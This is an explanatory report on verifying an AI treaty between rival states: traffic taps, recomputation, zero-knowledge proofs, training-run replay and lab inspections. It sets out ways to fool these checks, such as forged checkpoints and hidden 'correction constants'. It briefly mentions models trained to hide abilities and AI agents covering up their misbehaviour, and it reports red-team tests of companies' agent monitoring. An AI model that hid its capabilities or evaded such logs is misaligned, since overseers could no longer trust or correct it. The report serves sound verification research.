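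Trust is a bigger obstacle. Chinese officials would have to believe that no American agency could forge a signature from an Nvidia chip, and American officials would need the same assurance about Huawei. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the circuit's layout. This kind of sabotage is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make advanced processors that two rival states can both trust.

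Taps avoid much of this problem because both governments can check their output and engineers can fit them to existing data centers. The basic technology is already in use. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network, and about 100 US service providers have a probe that copies communications for lawful interception. Neither system has to resist a hostile government. Cankaya knows of no commercial tap that hashes traffic at full speed, although researchers have mostly solved the problem of doing so. The target is to keep the cost of a retrofit below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Whether engineers can meet this target depends partly on how much other traffic shares the fibers with the requests and answers.

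Taps work best for inference, because a pod can keep its heaviest traffic inside and exchange mostly text with the outside. A training run, by contrast, may occupy a whole data center, with chips constantly exchanging huge amounts of data. The verifier would then have to treat the entire cluster as one pod, or tap the much faster cables inside it and record traffic at random moments.

A cheaper approach infers the type of job from its side effects, without examining its content. Chips in a training run tend to work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while power use during inference varies with customer demand over the day. Cankaya describes an AI agent built by Hausenloy and Li that uses power, temperature, memory use and clock speed to infer whether the job is training or inference and how large the model is. Operators already collect most of these measurements. But Scher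 and Thiergart warned that a state could disguise training by running it somewhat slower. Cankaya considers such coarse evidence insufficient against a covert program, and it is clearly insufficient for enforcing rules about what a model may do. It could still help enforce a cap on training by triggering inspections.

The slow links that Scher and Thiergart propose between groups of chips could make forbidden training impractical, which would reduce the verifier's need to record it. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would let about 2.5 million tokens leave a group each second, at four bytes each, but sending the 2-terabyte update for a trillion-weight model would take 56 hours. However, if compression made the update a hundred times smaller, sending it would take 33 minutes, and a prover who exchanged updates only every few hours would lose little time. Memory is another obstacle for the prover.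 A full training copy of that model needs about 200 H100s, so a group of 128 couldn't hold one, but a group of newer chips with more memory could. Link limits are still attractive because they reveal almost nothing about the prover's work. Their main drawback is for honest users, since a limit that suits text would be far too low for a service that generates video.

Any scheme that guards the cables also has to stop data from leaving by other routes, such as radio signals or small changes in the power supply. Cankaya thinks that holding this leakage below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating it. That limit would stop a prover from smuggling out a trained model, since sending 2 terabytes at one kilobit a second would take about 500 years. But it would not protect the prover from the verifier's machines in the evaluation cluster, where leaking even a few bits could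 matter.

### Why two honest runs can differ

Recomputation is complicated because the same model often gives different answers to the same question, even when the operator turns off all deliberate randomness. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of one large model produced 80 different outputs.

The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps only three digits would add 100 + 0.4 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests they are processing together. The differences are tiny, but occasionally two possible next words are almost tied and a difference this small decides which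 one the model picks, which can change everything it writes after that.

One solution is to fix the order of the additions. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have recently adopted ways to do this, according to *LLM-42* (2026). *LLM-42* proposes generating text normally, repeating the calculation in a fixed order, and withdrawing any words that differ before the customer receives them. Cankaya would instead record the details that determine the order. The chip type, weights, software and division of work among chips stay the same for long periods, so only the number of requests processed together has to be logged continuously. The evaluation cluster could then reproduce the original rounding, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using software he had not optimised for speed.

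Karvonen and colleagues accept small differences and measure them. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The server adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total, which is why a chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. The random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*. If the verifier knows the seed, it can generate the same random numbers and see which token it would have picked:

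difference = total of the verifier's token − total of the prover's token

Both totals come from the verifier's own calculation. If its best token has a total of 8.31 and the prover's token has 8.29, the difference is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the prover's token had a total of 5.10, the difference would be 3.21, which would suggest a different model or seed. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Because the verifier already has the text, it can test a whole answer at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

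To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the approved model on trusted machines of every permitted type, averages the differences over batches of tokens, and records how large the average gets in these honest runs. The verifier then flags any batch from the prover whose average difference exceeds the tolerance.

The researchers tested this by secretly changing the model's settings. Their hardest tests included *quantization*, which stores the weights as less precise numbers and changes the answers only slightly. Given 300 tokens (around 200 words) from the unaltered model and 300 from a version cut to 4-bit weights, the method would correctly tell which was which more than 99.9% of the time. A variant that compares compressed copies of the model's internal values needed only two tokens.

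The method worked less well when the honest machines used different types of chip. With Nvidia A100 and H200 chips both permitted, it still caught large changes to a 30-billion-weight model but had trouble detecting a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. It performed well again when the prover and verifier both used H200s. A treaty that permitted many kinds of chip would therefore need a wider tolerance, more tokens per check, or separate limits for each type.

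*TOPLOC*, an earlier method that fingerprints a model's internal values, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It made no errors in its own tests, which included changes in precision, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single tolerance missed small changes such as quantization. They also point out that such a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text. The prover could have produced the text some other way and run it through the model afterwards, which is why the seed matters.

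Without the prover's cooperation, a verifier can do much less. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews a test that compares a public service's answers with samples from a reference copy of the model. The test's median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%. A verifier could use the test on a public chatbot, but not on work that never reaches the public.

### Proving the answer without opening the record

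A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the prover convince the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be: "The model whose hash you received in January gave this answer to this question." The prover's secrets would then never have to enter a machine that the verifier supplied. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers rewrite the model as a fixed series of calculations with whole numbers.
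2. The prover runs it and commits to all the intermediate results.
3. The proof system turns these results into polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 2, in such a way that two of them are identical if every step was correct.
4. The prover has to show that the two polynomials have the same value at a random point. A hash of the prover's own commitments determines the point, so the prover can't choose a convenient one.

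One random point is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the point is chosen from *N* possible points, a false claim passes the check with a probability of at most *d*/*N*. With a degree of one million and 2^124 possible points, this bound is about 1 in 2^104. The prover also mixes extra random numbers into the commitments and answers to hide the secrets.

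Until recently, the technique was far too slow for language models. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one and compares it with the other, FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with outside researchers.

| System | Weights in the tested model | Tokens proved per second on one GPU | Hides the weights |
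|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | Yes |

The three tests used different GPUs and lengths of text, so the speeds are not strictly comparable. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. The overhead for FlashProve is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The verifier does less work, since it can check a Sable proof in 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core.

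A 95-fold overhead would make it impractical to prove every answer, but the prover only has to prove a sample. Cankaya calculated that even with zkLLM, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. At FlashProve's speed, a single GPU could prove about 9,400 passages of 1,024 tokens a day. The most capable models are probably larger and often handle much longer texts, so their proofs would take more computation. Cankaya has since written that his draft underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs could be practical, and that they could remove much of the need for an isolated cluster.

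Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking AI pacing requirements as one possible use of provable inference. The two current systems would need several improvements first. Both produce proofs for a whole-number version of a model, while companies normally serve models that use rounded decimals. In one test, Sable's whole-number version picked the same most likely token as the original model at only 86.3% of positions. On two other models, its scores on standard knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within two points of the originals' scores. A prover would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proofs would not match the recorded traffic.

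Solberg notes that FlashProve checks one token per proof by default and does not check the random choice of words. Sable covers the entire answer, but each proof leaks a little information, and an outsider could reconstruct secret weights from about 20,000 of them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out the more ambitious goal of proving that an ordinary production model stayed within a public tolerance, while hiding its weights and structure.

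Some schemes are much faster but offer weaker guarantees. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof. The prover then opens only a random path through the model's internal values. But each opening includes some of the real weights, which a company with a secret model would be reluctant to give a rival government. Special chips might speed up full proofs instead. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed 20 designs and found that researchers had tested only three of them on machine learning, all with an older kind of image-recognition model.

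Even if every proof were perfect, a prover could prove the permitted requests and omit a forbidden one. The verifier still needs taps, or some other trustworthy record, to establish which jobs need proving.

| Method | Scarcest skill | Added cost | Readiness | What the verifier might learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | Chip security | Low, once the chips have them | Partly available, but rivals may not trust them | Little, unless there is a back door |
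| Taps and recomputation | Tap design, machine-learning systems | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Many parts on sale, full system untested | Secrets, if the cluster leaks |
| Power and activity readings | Data analysis | Low | Demonstrated, but easy to mislead | General pattern of work |
| Limits on links | Network engineering | Slower service for some users | Equipment exists, effect on training uncertain | Almost nothing |
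| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptography | 41 to 95 times the cost of each sampled job | Working prototypes | Almost nothing, if the proof hides the weights |

### What a false alarm costs

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier that made 10,000 checks a day would get about 100 false alarms from an honest prover. If one job did break the rules and the test caught it, investigators would have to find that violation among about 100 false alarms. Switching off a pod of 300 chips for a day after each alarm would cost $14,400 at $2 per chip per hour, so 100 alarms a day would cost about $1.4 million.

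Testing a second sample from the same pod helps if the errors are independent, because only 1% of the false alarms, or about one a day, would recur. If the cause is lasting, such as a software update that changed the order of additions, both samples would fail. The verifier could run the new software on its own machines and widen the tolerance to include it. But it should be careful how often it agrees, because a prover who kept asking for more permitted configurations could gradually make the tolerance wide enough to hide something.

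Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling a fault from a violation the *attribution problem*. A mismatch could come from a secret job, a mistake in the screening software or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory. His design relies on deterrence, which works if:

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

A cheat who can pass off any mismatch as a malfunction has little to fear from being caught, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a treaty violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to study typical false alarms before the system starts and to agree on how to investigate. They could first look for a missing log entry, then rerun the job on the original type of chip, then open more records from the same pod, and finally send inspectors to the hardware. The pattern of mismatches would also help,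 because random memory errors should be spread across the whole fleet. A series of mismatches from one pod, always at night, would deserve much more attention.

False alarms can also leak information. If the verifier's computer in the evaluation cluster deliberately disagrees with the others, the cluster releases nothing, and that lack of output conveys one bit. A dishonest verifier could repeat this to send out a secret bit by bit. Cankaya would have the parties investigate the equipment itself once the number of faults passes a set limit.

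The software that judges whether a use is forbidden will probably cause the hardest disputes. Unlike checking a model against a permitted list, deciding whether a conversation about viruses was medical research or weapons work has no definite answer, and a user could write text to mislead the AI system that reviews it. If the records are kept, the verifier can screen them again with better software, but an old request could then raise an alarm years later.

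### Who could do the work

Network technicians can install the taps. They find every fiber that leaves the pod, fit the splitters, and measure the light to make sure enough still reaches the chips. To check a tap, they send a known file through the cable and confirm that the expected hash comes out. On later visits, they can repeat this test, check the seals, and look for new cables. Ordinary staff can send the challenges, track deadlines, and record when a prover fails to produce a file, because software decides whether a hash matches.

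Designing the system requires several kinds of specialist. Chip-security engineers have to make a tap that neither government can secretly control. Cryptographers decide how the tap hashes and signs the traffic, and look for mistakes in proof systems, which can survive careful work. For example, FlashProve's designers verified the mathematics of their protocol by computer but only tested the programs that carry it out, so those programs could still contain errors. Machine-learning systems engineers, who know how large models run across many chips, set the tolerances and make recomputation possible.

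The field is still small. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, counted about 40 people at an early workshop on verifying AI treaties. A May 2026 workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Its sessions covered secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and sensors, and few attendees will be expert in more than one of these subjects.

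Once the system was running, specialists would spend most of their time on unexplained mismatches. If it raised 100 alarms a day and technicians and software traced 95 of them to a missing log entry or an unreported update, five would remain. At two days of work each, those five would occupy ten machine-learning systems engineers full time.

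## Checking a declared training run

A verifier can rerun a chatbot request in seconds, but a large training run may occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Rerunning whole jobs of that size is infeasible. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did this would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. The verifier has to start from the developer's own account of the run and test it for a small fraction of the original cost.

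### What the developer hands over

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this account a *training transcript*. A declaration under a treaty would contain the transcript and a record of the hardware:

- the code that trains the model and defines its structure
- the settings, such as how strongly each batch of data may change the weights, and the seed for any random numbers
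- the training data, in the order in which the model received it
- *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals, together with the running averages that the program needs to resume training from that point
- the serial numbers of the chips and the times when they worked on the run

Developers already save checkpoints so that they don't have to start again when chips fail. The prover would keep the files and give the verifier a hash of each checkpoint soon after saving it, so that the prover could not alter the record of the run later.

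Storing checkpoints is a manageable burden. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes, so saving 10,000 of them would fill about 7,000 large hard disks. At $400 each, the disks would cost $2.8 million, while the chips for a run of this size would cost around $170 million at $2 per chip per hour.

### Arithmetic for an auditor

The cheapest check is to work out whether the declared model, data and chips fit together. For a standard language model:

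training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, with one multiplication and one addition to predict the token and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of an H100's top speed, the run takes 83 million chip-hours, or about 100 days on 35,000 chips. The auditor compares this figure with the chip-hours recorded in the data center's logs.

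Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 show how this check would work in practice. The largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total as in Meta's own report. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the work should have taken about 26.4 million chip-hours, but Meta reported 30.8 million. The gap isn't suspicious, since chips sit idle while others finish, and they crash and restart. But under a treaty, a developer would have to explain the extra 4.4 million chip-hours, because they are enough for another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run.

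An auditor with a spreadsheet can find that gap but can't tell whether the explanation is true. Suppose a developer claims that its 35,000 chips averaged 3 × 10^14 operations a second when they really averaged 4 × 10^14. The declared run would account for every chip-hour but only three quarters of the computation, and the other 3 × 10^25 FLOP could have gone to something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster as an open research question. For now, the judgment depends on engineers who have tuned similar jobs and know what speeds are plausible.

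### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every token uses every weight. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only a few of the model's sections. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Training a model like this on 20 trillion tokens would need about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the figure for a standard model of the same size. The auditor therefore has to count the weights each token uses, so someone has to read the code. In this example, a developer who falsely declared a standard model to be a mixture of experts could hide 97% of the computing.

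Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem, because the training token count leaves out much of the work. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight. If the model makes 64 attempts at each problem and the developer trains it on eight of them, the formula counts 48 units of work (6 × 8) and misses the 128 used to generate the attempts (2 × 64). Chips also usually run well below their top speed while generating text, so an honestly declared reinforcement-learning run can use far more chip-hours than a verifier would expect from its FLOP.

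Much the same happens when a developer uses one model to write training data for another. *SKT* (2026) describes a data pipeline in which a teacher model attempts each task until one attempt passes the checks. The pipeline discards failed attempts, so a task with no successful attempt adds nothing to the data. Suppose a teacher with a trillion weights writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps one trillion to train a student with 100 billion weights. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but writing its data takes 2 × 10^25, about 33 times as much. The pipeline does record the outcome of every attempt, though, and a treaty could require such records.

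Training one model (the student) to imitate a stronger one (the teacher) is called *distillation*, and it can transfer abilities with very little compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, prepared with its R1 model, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47%. Negotiators would have to decide whether the teacher's training counts towards the student's limit. If it doesn't, a country with one very large old model could keep producing capable students without exceeding the cap. If it does, the verifier has to identify the teacher model.

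*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that total training FLOP reveals too little to protect against covert development. That seems right when the cheat is a determined state, but checking the FLOP arithmetic is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and forces a cheat to keep the weights, tokens, chips and dates consistent with one another.

### Running parts of the training again

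A developer with consistent numbers could still have trained on different data. To test for this, the verifier divides the run into segments, each lasting from one checkpoint to the next, and replays a few of them:

1. After the prover has committed to all the checkpoints, the verifier picks a segment at random.
2. The prover loads the starting checkpoint, code and data into a secure evaluation cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
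3. The cluster trains the model on the declared data until the end of the segment.
4. Software compares the resulting weights with the prover's next checkpoint.

The two sets of weights will differ slightly because of rounding, so the comparison needs a tolerance:

replay error = distance between the two results ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

If honest replays on the permitted chips produce errors up to 1%, an error of 20% means something other than the declared training happened in that segment.

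With 10,000 segments, replaying 299 takes 3% of the original computing and has a 95% chance of revealing cheating that affects 1% of the segments. For the trillion-weight model, 3% is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 1,000 chips 104 days. An evaluation cluster for training would therefore be a small data center, much bigger than the few machines needed to check inference. It could replay many segments at once, because each replay needs only its own starting checkpoint and data.

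To reduce the verifier's share of the work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover rerun the chosen segment on its own chips and save, say, 100 checkpoints. The verifier would then replay only some of the short stretches between them. A dishonest prover might fit the false step into a single stretch, so the verifier should first check whether the weights moved unusually far in any of them.

Replay is much better at finding large deviations than small ones. If only ten of the 10,000 segments are false, 299 replays have a 26% chance of including at least one of them. Each segment contains two billion tokens, so those ten could hold 20 billion tokens of forbidden material, such as biological sequences or code for attacking computer networks. A breach of that size would matter little under a cap on FLOP, but it could be disastrous under a rule about data.

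### How to forge a training run

Replay began as a way to settle arguments about ownership. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed *Proof-of-Learning*, in which a developer shows that a model is its own by producing the history of its training. A thief who had stolen only the final weights would have to invent a history, and reruns of selected segments were supposed to expose it. Other researchers soon found several ways to cheat:

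- choose a "random" starting point that is already close to the final weights
- alter or reorder the training examples so that each step pushes the weights in a chosen direction
- glue the beginning of one run to the end of another
- fill the gap between two runs with invented checkpoints that are mixtures of both

A state is more dangerous than a thief as a forger of training records because it has the real training history to work from. Shavit notes that a state might also be willing to pay twice the cost of the original run to disguise that run.

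Shavit proposed tying the transcript to the chips. Each chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days, and record a hash of the weights in its memory. When inspectors later read the hash, the prover would have to produce a transcript containing exactly those weights. The prover could not predict when the chip would record a hash, and would struggle to find another believable transcript that contained the same billions of weights.

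Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would require. To detect a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days with 90% probability, in a world with 10 million AI chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each could examine 1,000 a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes that the chips have trustworthy recording software, which is the part that rival governments would find hardest to accept. It also assumes a reliable test for forged transcripts, a problem Shavit had not solved.

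Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then tried to solve it with a formula that turns the hashes of all the training data into the random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the data would change the whole order. A forger therefore can't know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given example, and so can't design that example to push them in a particular direction.

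They also found that a language model is better at predicting text it has just trained on, an effect that peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. A verifier can look for this trace of each segment's data without retraining anything, and testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original run's compute. In experiments on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million weights, glued runs stood out because the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data. Invented checkpoints lacked the usual peak. The test also detected when the developer had skipped 5% of the declared data.

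However, it can't detect extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which text to look for. Replay can reveal such data if the verifier picks the right segment. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the replayed weights ended up measurably far from the reported ones. Unusually large changes in the weights can help the verifier choose a segment, but a prover could hide them by leaving out as much declared data as it added, or perhaps by secretly making each adjustment smaller for a while. Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss modest additions confined to a few segments.

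### Newer tests on small models

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, compared replay with a statistical model that looks for abnormal patterns in training records. The statistical model caught crude tampering, but no statistical detector they tried could distinguish honest runs from runs fabricated out of genuine statistics. Only replay exposed those fabrications. Replay's detection rate roughly matched the sampling formula. The models they tested had at most 500,000 weights, and the full method requires the verifier to train its own reference model, which would be too expensive for a very large run.

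The tolerance is another weak point, because a careful cheater can stay just within it. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who knew the rules and used the permitted deviation to change the model's answers to chosen questions while barely changing its overall test scores. The attack got past Proof-of-Learning and the memory test of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting each. It never succeeded against OVIG, which compares *gradients*, the adjustments to the model's weights calculated from each batch of data. The training program often shrinks these adjustments before applying them, so comparing the weights can understate a deviation. OVIG added 14.3% computing overhead.

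The results come from fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model, and OVIG's rules are designed for a contractor who wants to be paid and stands to lose a deposit. A government hiding a military project has different incentives. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the running averages stored with each checkpoint, which a treaty verifier would have to address. In their tests with fixed settings, OVIG wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5% of the time. At 0.5% per segment, 299 replays of an honest run would still produce one or two false alarms on average.

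*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) came closest to the conditions of a real training run. Its system records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with hashes of the data, and replays 1% of the updates. Changing only a few weights would alter the fingerprint, and a change designed to preserve the fingerprint would have to alter many weights, which replay should reveal. The system reliably detected added, removed and substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model, and it slowed training by at most 19%.

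Liu and Sharma's largest model had 2 billion weights, one five-hundredth as many as a trillion-weight model. The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines and signs the records. They assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program. That may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, which they built it for, but an intelligence agency would have months to reverse-engineer the program.

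A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to show anyone the transcript. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, involves random choices, and consists of steps that each depend on the ones before. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), propose proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation and tying them to records from network taps. Each proof would also include a running total of FLOP, and no valid proof could exist for a step that took the total over the cap. They expect a working prototype in about three years, and they expect the method to add roughly 2% to 10% to training costs.

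That is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and the proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. It covers only the initial training of standard models, so mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centers would all need extra work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops a kind of proof that takes less computation. This proof shows that a model reaches a stated score, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. It can't help enforce a cap, because it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

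Existing methods have a serious gap when it comes to reinforcement learning. The model produces its own training data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. Developers can record each attempt and replay the simulated task with the same random seed, but *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) warns that such a replay does not certify the training process. A more complete check would require the developer to hash each batch of attempts before training on it. The verifier could then rerun both the model that generated the attempts and the training update that followed. Nobody has shown that this works on a large run.

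### Data and code that pass every replay

A perfect replay shows that the declared code and data produced the declared checkpoints, but someone still has to examine the code and data to determine whether the declared work follows the rules. Designs for network taps generally don't cover this step, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explicitly excludes it.

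Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take one person more than 100,000 years to read without a break, so software has to do most of the reading. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a fixed cap on the share of the data that may trigger a public filter. The evaluation cluster could check compliance on a random sample, and ordinary staff could run the filter and report the percentage. But a developer can also test its data against a public filter, and could disguise genetic sequences as, for example, columns of laboratory measurements. Recognising the disguised sequences would take both a biologist and someone who knows what a model can learn from data in an unfamiliar format.

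A developer could hide even more in the code. Suppose the developer trains on forbidden data somewhere else and saves the resulting weight changes in a 5-gigabyte file of "correction constants". The declared training program loads this file and adds a few of the constants to the weights at every step. Because the file is part of the declaration, every replay reproduces its effect exactly and passes. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool partial replays as an unsolved problem. An ordinary programmer could confirm that the program loads the file, but an engineer who has trained large models would also know that normal training programs have no such file and would ask why this one needs it.

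Training runs also contain many innocent oddities. Engineers skip batches of data that make training unstable, restart from old checkpoints, and change settings halfway through. A reviewer without experience training models would either flag dozens of these decisions or learn to accept any explanation. AI models could read all the code and list the decisions most worth questioning, but someone would still have to judge whether the developer's explanations made sense.

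### Where the model really started

The easiest way to hide training is to do it before the declared run begins. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who first trains a model on private data and then continues with the approved data. Replaying the second stage would not detect this, because that stage was run as declared.

A technician working for the verifier can easily check a claim that training started from random weights, by generating those weights from the declared seed and comparing them with the first checkpoint. The training log provides another check because it records the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can do little better than guess, so its loss should begin near the natural logarithm of 100,000, or about 11.5. If the first entry is 3, the model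 had already been trained on text.

Many legitimate runs start from an existing model. The verifier then also needs the transcripts for that model and any earlier models it came from, back to a random initialization. Models that anyone can download may not have these transcripts. The parties could agree on a list of permitted starting models, identified by their hashes, and decide how much earlier training to count for each.

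Distillation gets around these checks because the student model can start from random weights and train on exactly the data that the developer declared. The developer hides the teacher model that wrote the data. If the teacher ran on monitored chips, the network taps should have recorded its output, so the verifier could pick a few thousand synthetic documents and ask for the matching records. Text from a hidden site or a foreign company's chatbot would have no such records, but the developer might claim that people wrote it. Sometimes the text contains obvious evidence of its source, such as the name of the model that produced it, though a careful developer would remove this. Specialists would then have to look for subtler signs, such as thousands of answers that approach difficult problems in the same unusual way.

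### Does the result fit the effort?

Testing the finished model is a check that doesn't rely on the transcript. If a developer declares 10^24 FLOP and the model performs like others that took 10^26, the developer has to explain a hundredfold difference. Better methods could account for some of it. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a factor of 100 would represent about four years of progress. A single company might be one year ahead of everyone else, but a four-year lead would justify a much closer look at its data, starting model and chip-hours.

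Smaller differences are much harder to interpret. Shavit notes that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's practical abilities from its training FLOP. A high score may mean that the test questions were in the training data, so the verifier needs new questions. A low score isn't conclusive, because a developer can train a model to hide what it can do. To check for this, the verifier could train the model further on the task and see whether the ability appears suspiciously fast.

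Verifiers should check the operating records just as closely. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a run on 35,000 chips would be interrupted about 1,650 times in 100 days. If the log for such a run lists only 12 interruptions, the data center may have been exceptionally reliable, or someone may have written the log afterwards. People who have spent months keeping a run of this size going know how often chips fail, what the loss looks like after a restart, and which mistakes a real team makes. They could also tell whether the small trial runs that normally come before a large one are missing.

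As with chip manufacturing, the few people who have this experience mostly work for the companies under inspection or their rivals. Replays can stay inside the evaluation cluster, but an expert has to read the code and ask questions about it. An article in Lawfare notes that people remember what they see, while engineers can design software to retain nothing beyond the agreed answer. It describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which the parties could inspect each other's code. Such software suits questions the parties can write down in advance, such as how many documents trigger a filter. It helps less with the correction constants, which nobody would have thought to ask about. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides might eventually check complex properties without revealing secrets, but they caution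 that this depends on favourable advances in the technology. Until then, the prover would have to let a few human experts see some of its most valuable secrets.

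## Auditing AI companies from the inside

*Whole-lab inspection*, a 2026 proposal, would have the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. This would be a much larger concession than letting a few experts read training code. The inspectors would have read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would work beside employees in the offices and data centers, and could question anyone about their work.

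Supporters of the proposal say it needs no new technology. They say that AI companies already save records of their experiments, and that most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. A company would only have to give the inspectors read-only accounts. The inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most chips and ask what each one is for. They could also enforce rules that are too detailed for a network tap to check, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised. Supporters think it would be very hard to hide a forbidden training run under these conditions.

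However, inspectors reading a company's logs see only what the company's own systems recorded, whereas an air traffic controller can watch the runway directly. The claim holds only if the logs are complete, the inspectors understand them, and both governments accept how much the inspectors will learn.

### Logs that the company controls

Companies keep logs to fix faults, share out chips and bill customers. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, records every job that passes through it, but an administrator may be able to bypass it by connecting to a server directly and starting a job there. Administrators can often also delete log entries or switch off logging for a group of machines. An inspector with a read-only account would then see no obvious gap in the logs.

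Outside testers have found weaknesses in monitoring even at companies that wanted it to work. A staff member from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, later did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities. But a company hiding a project on its government's orders would run the monitoring itself and want it to fail. METR also warns that AI systems could cover up their own misbehavior, so companies need to protect their logs from the agents doing the work.

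The inspectors could have every log entry copied immediately to a machine they control, so that the company couldn't alter the record later. This takes only ordinary equipment, but it wouldn't reveal activity that the company never logged. To detect that, inspectors need records from outside the company's software, such as power readings or network taps. Whole-lab inspection could therefore start without new technology, but it would be much easier to fool until that technology arrived.

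### Reading messages and asking questions

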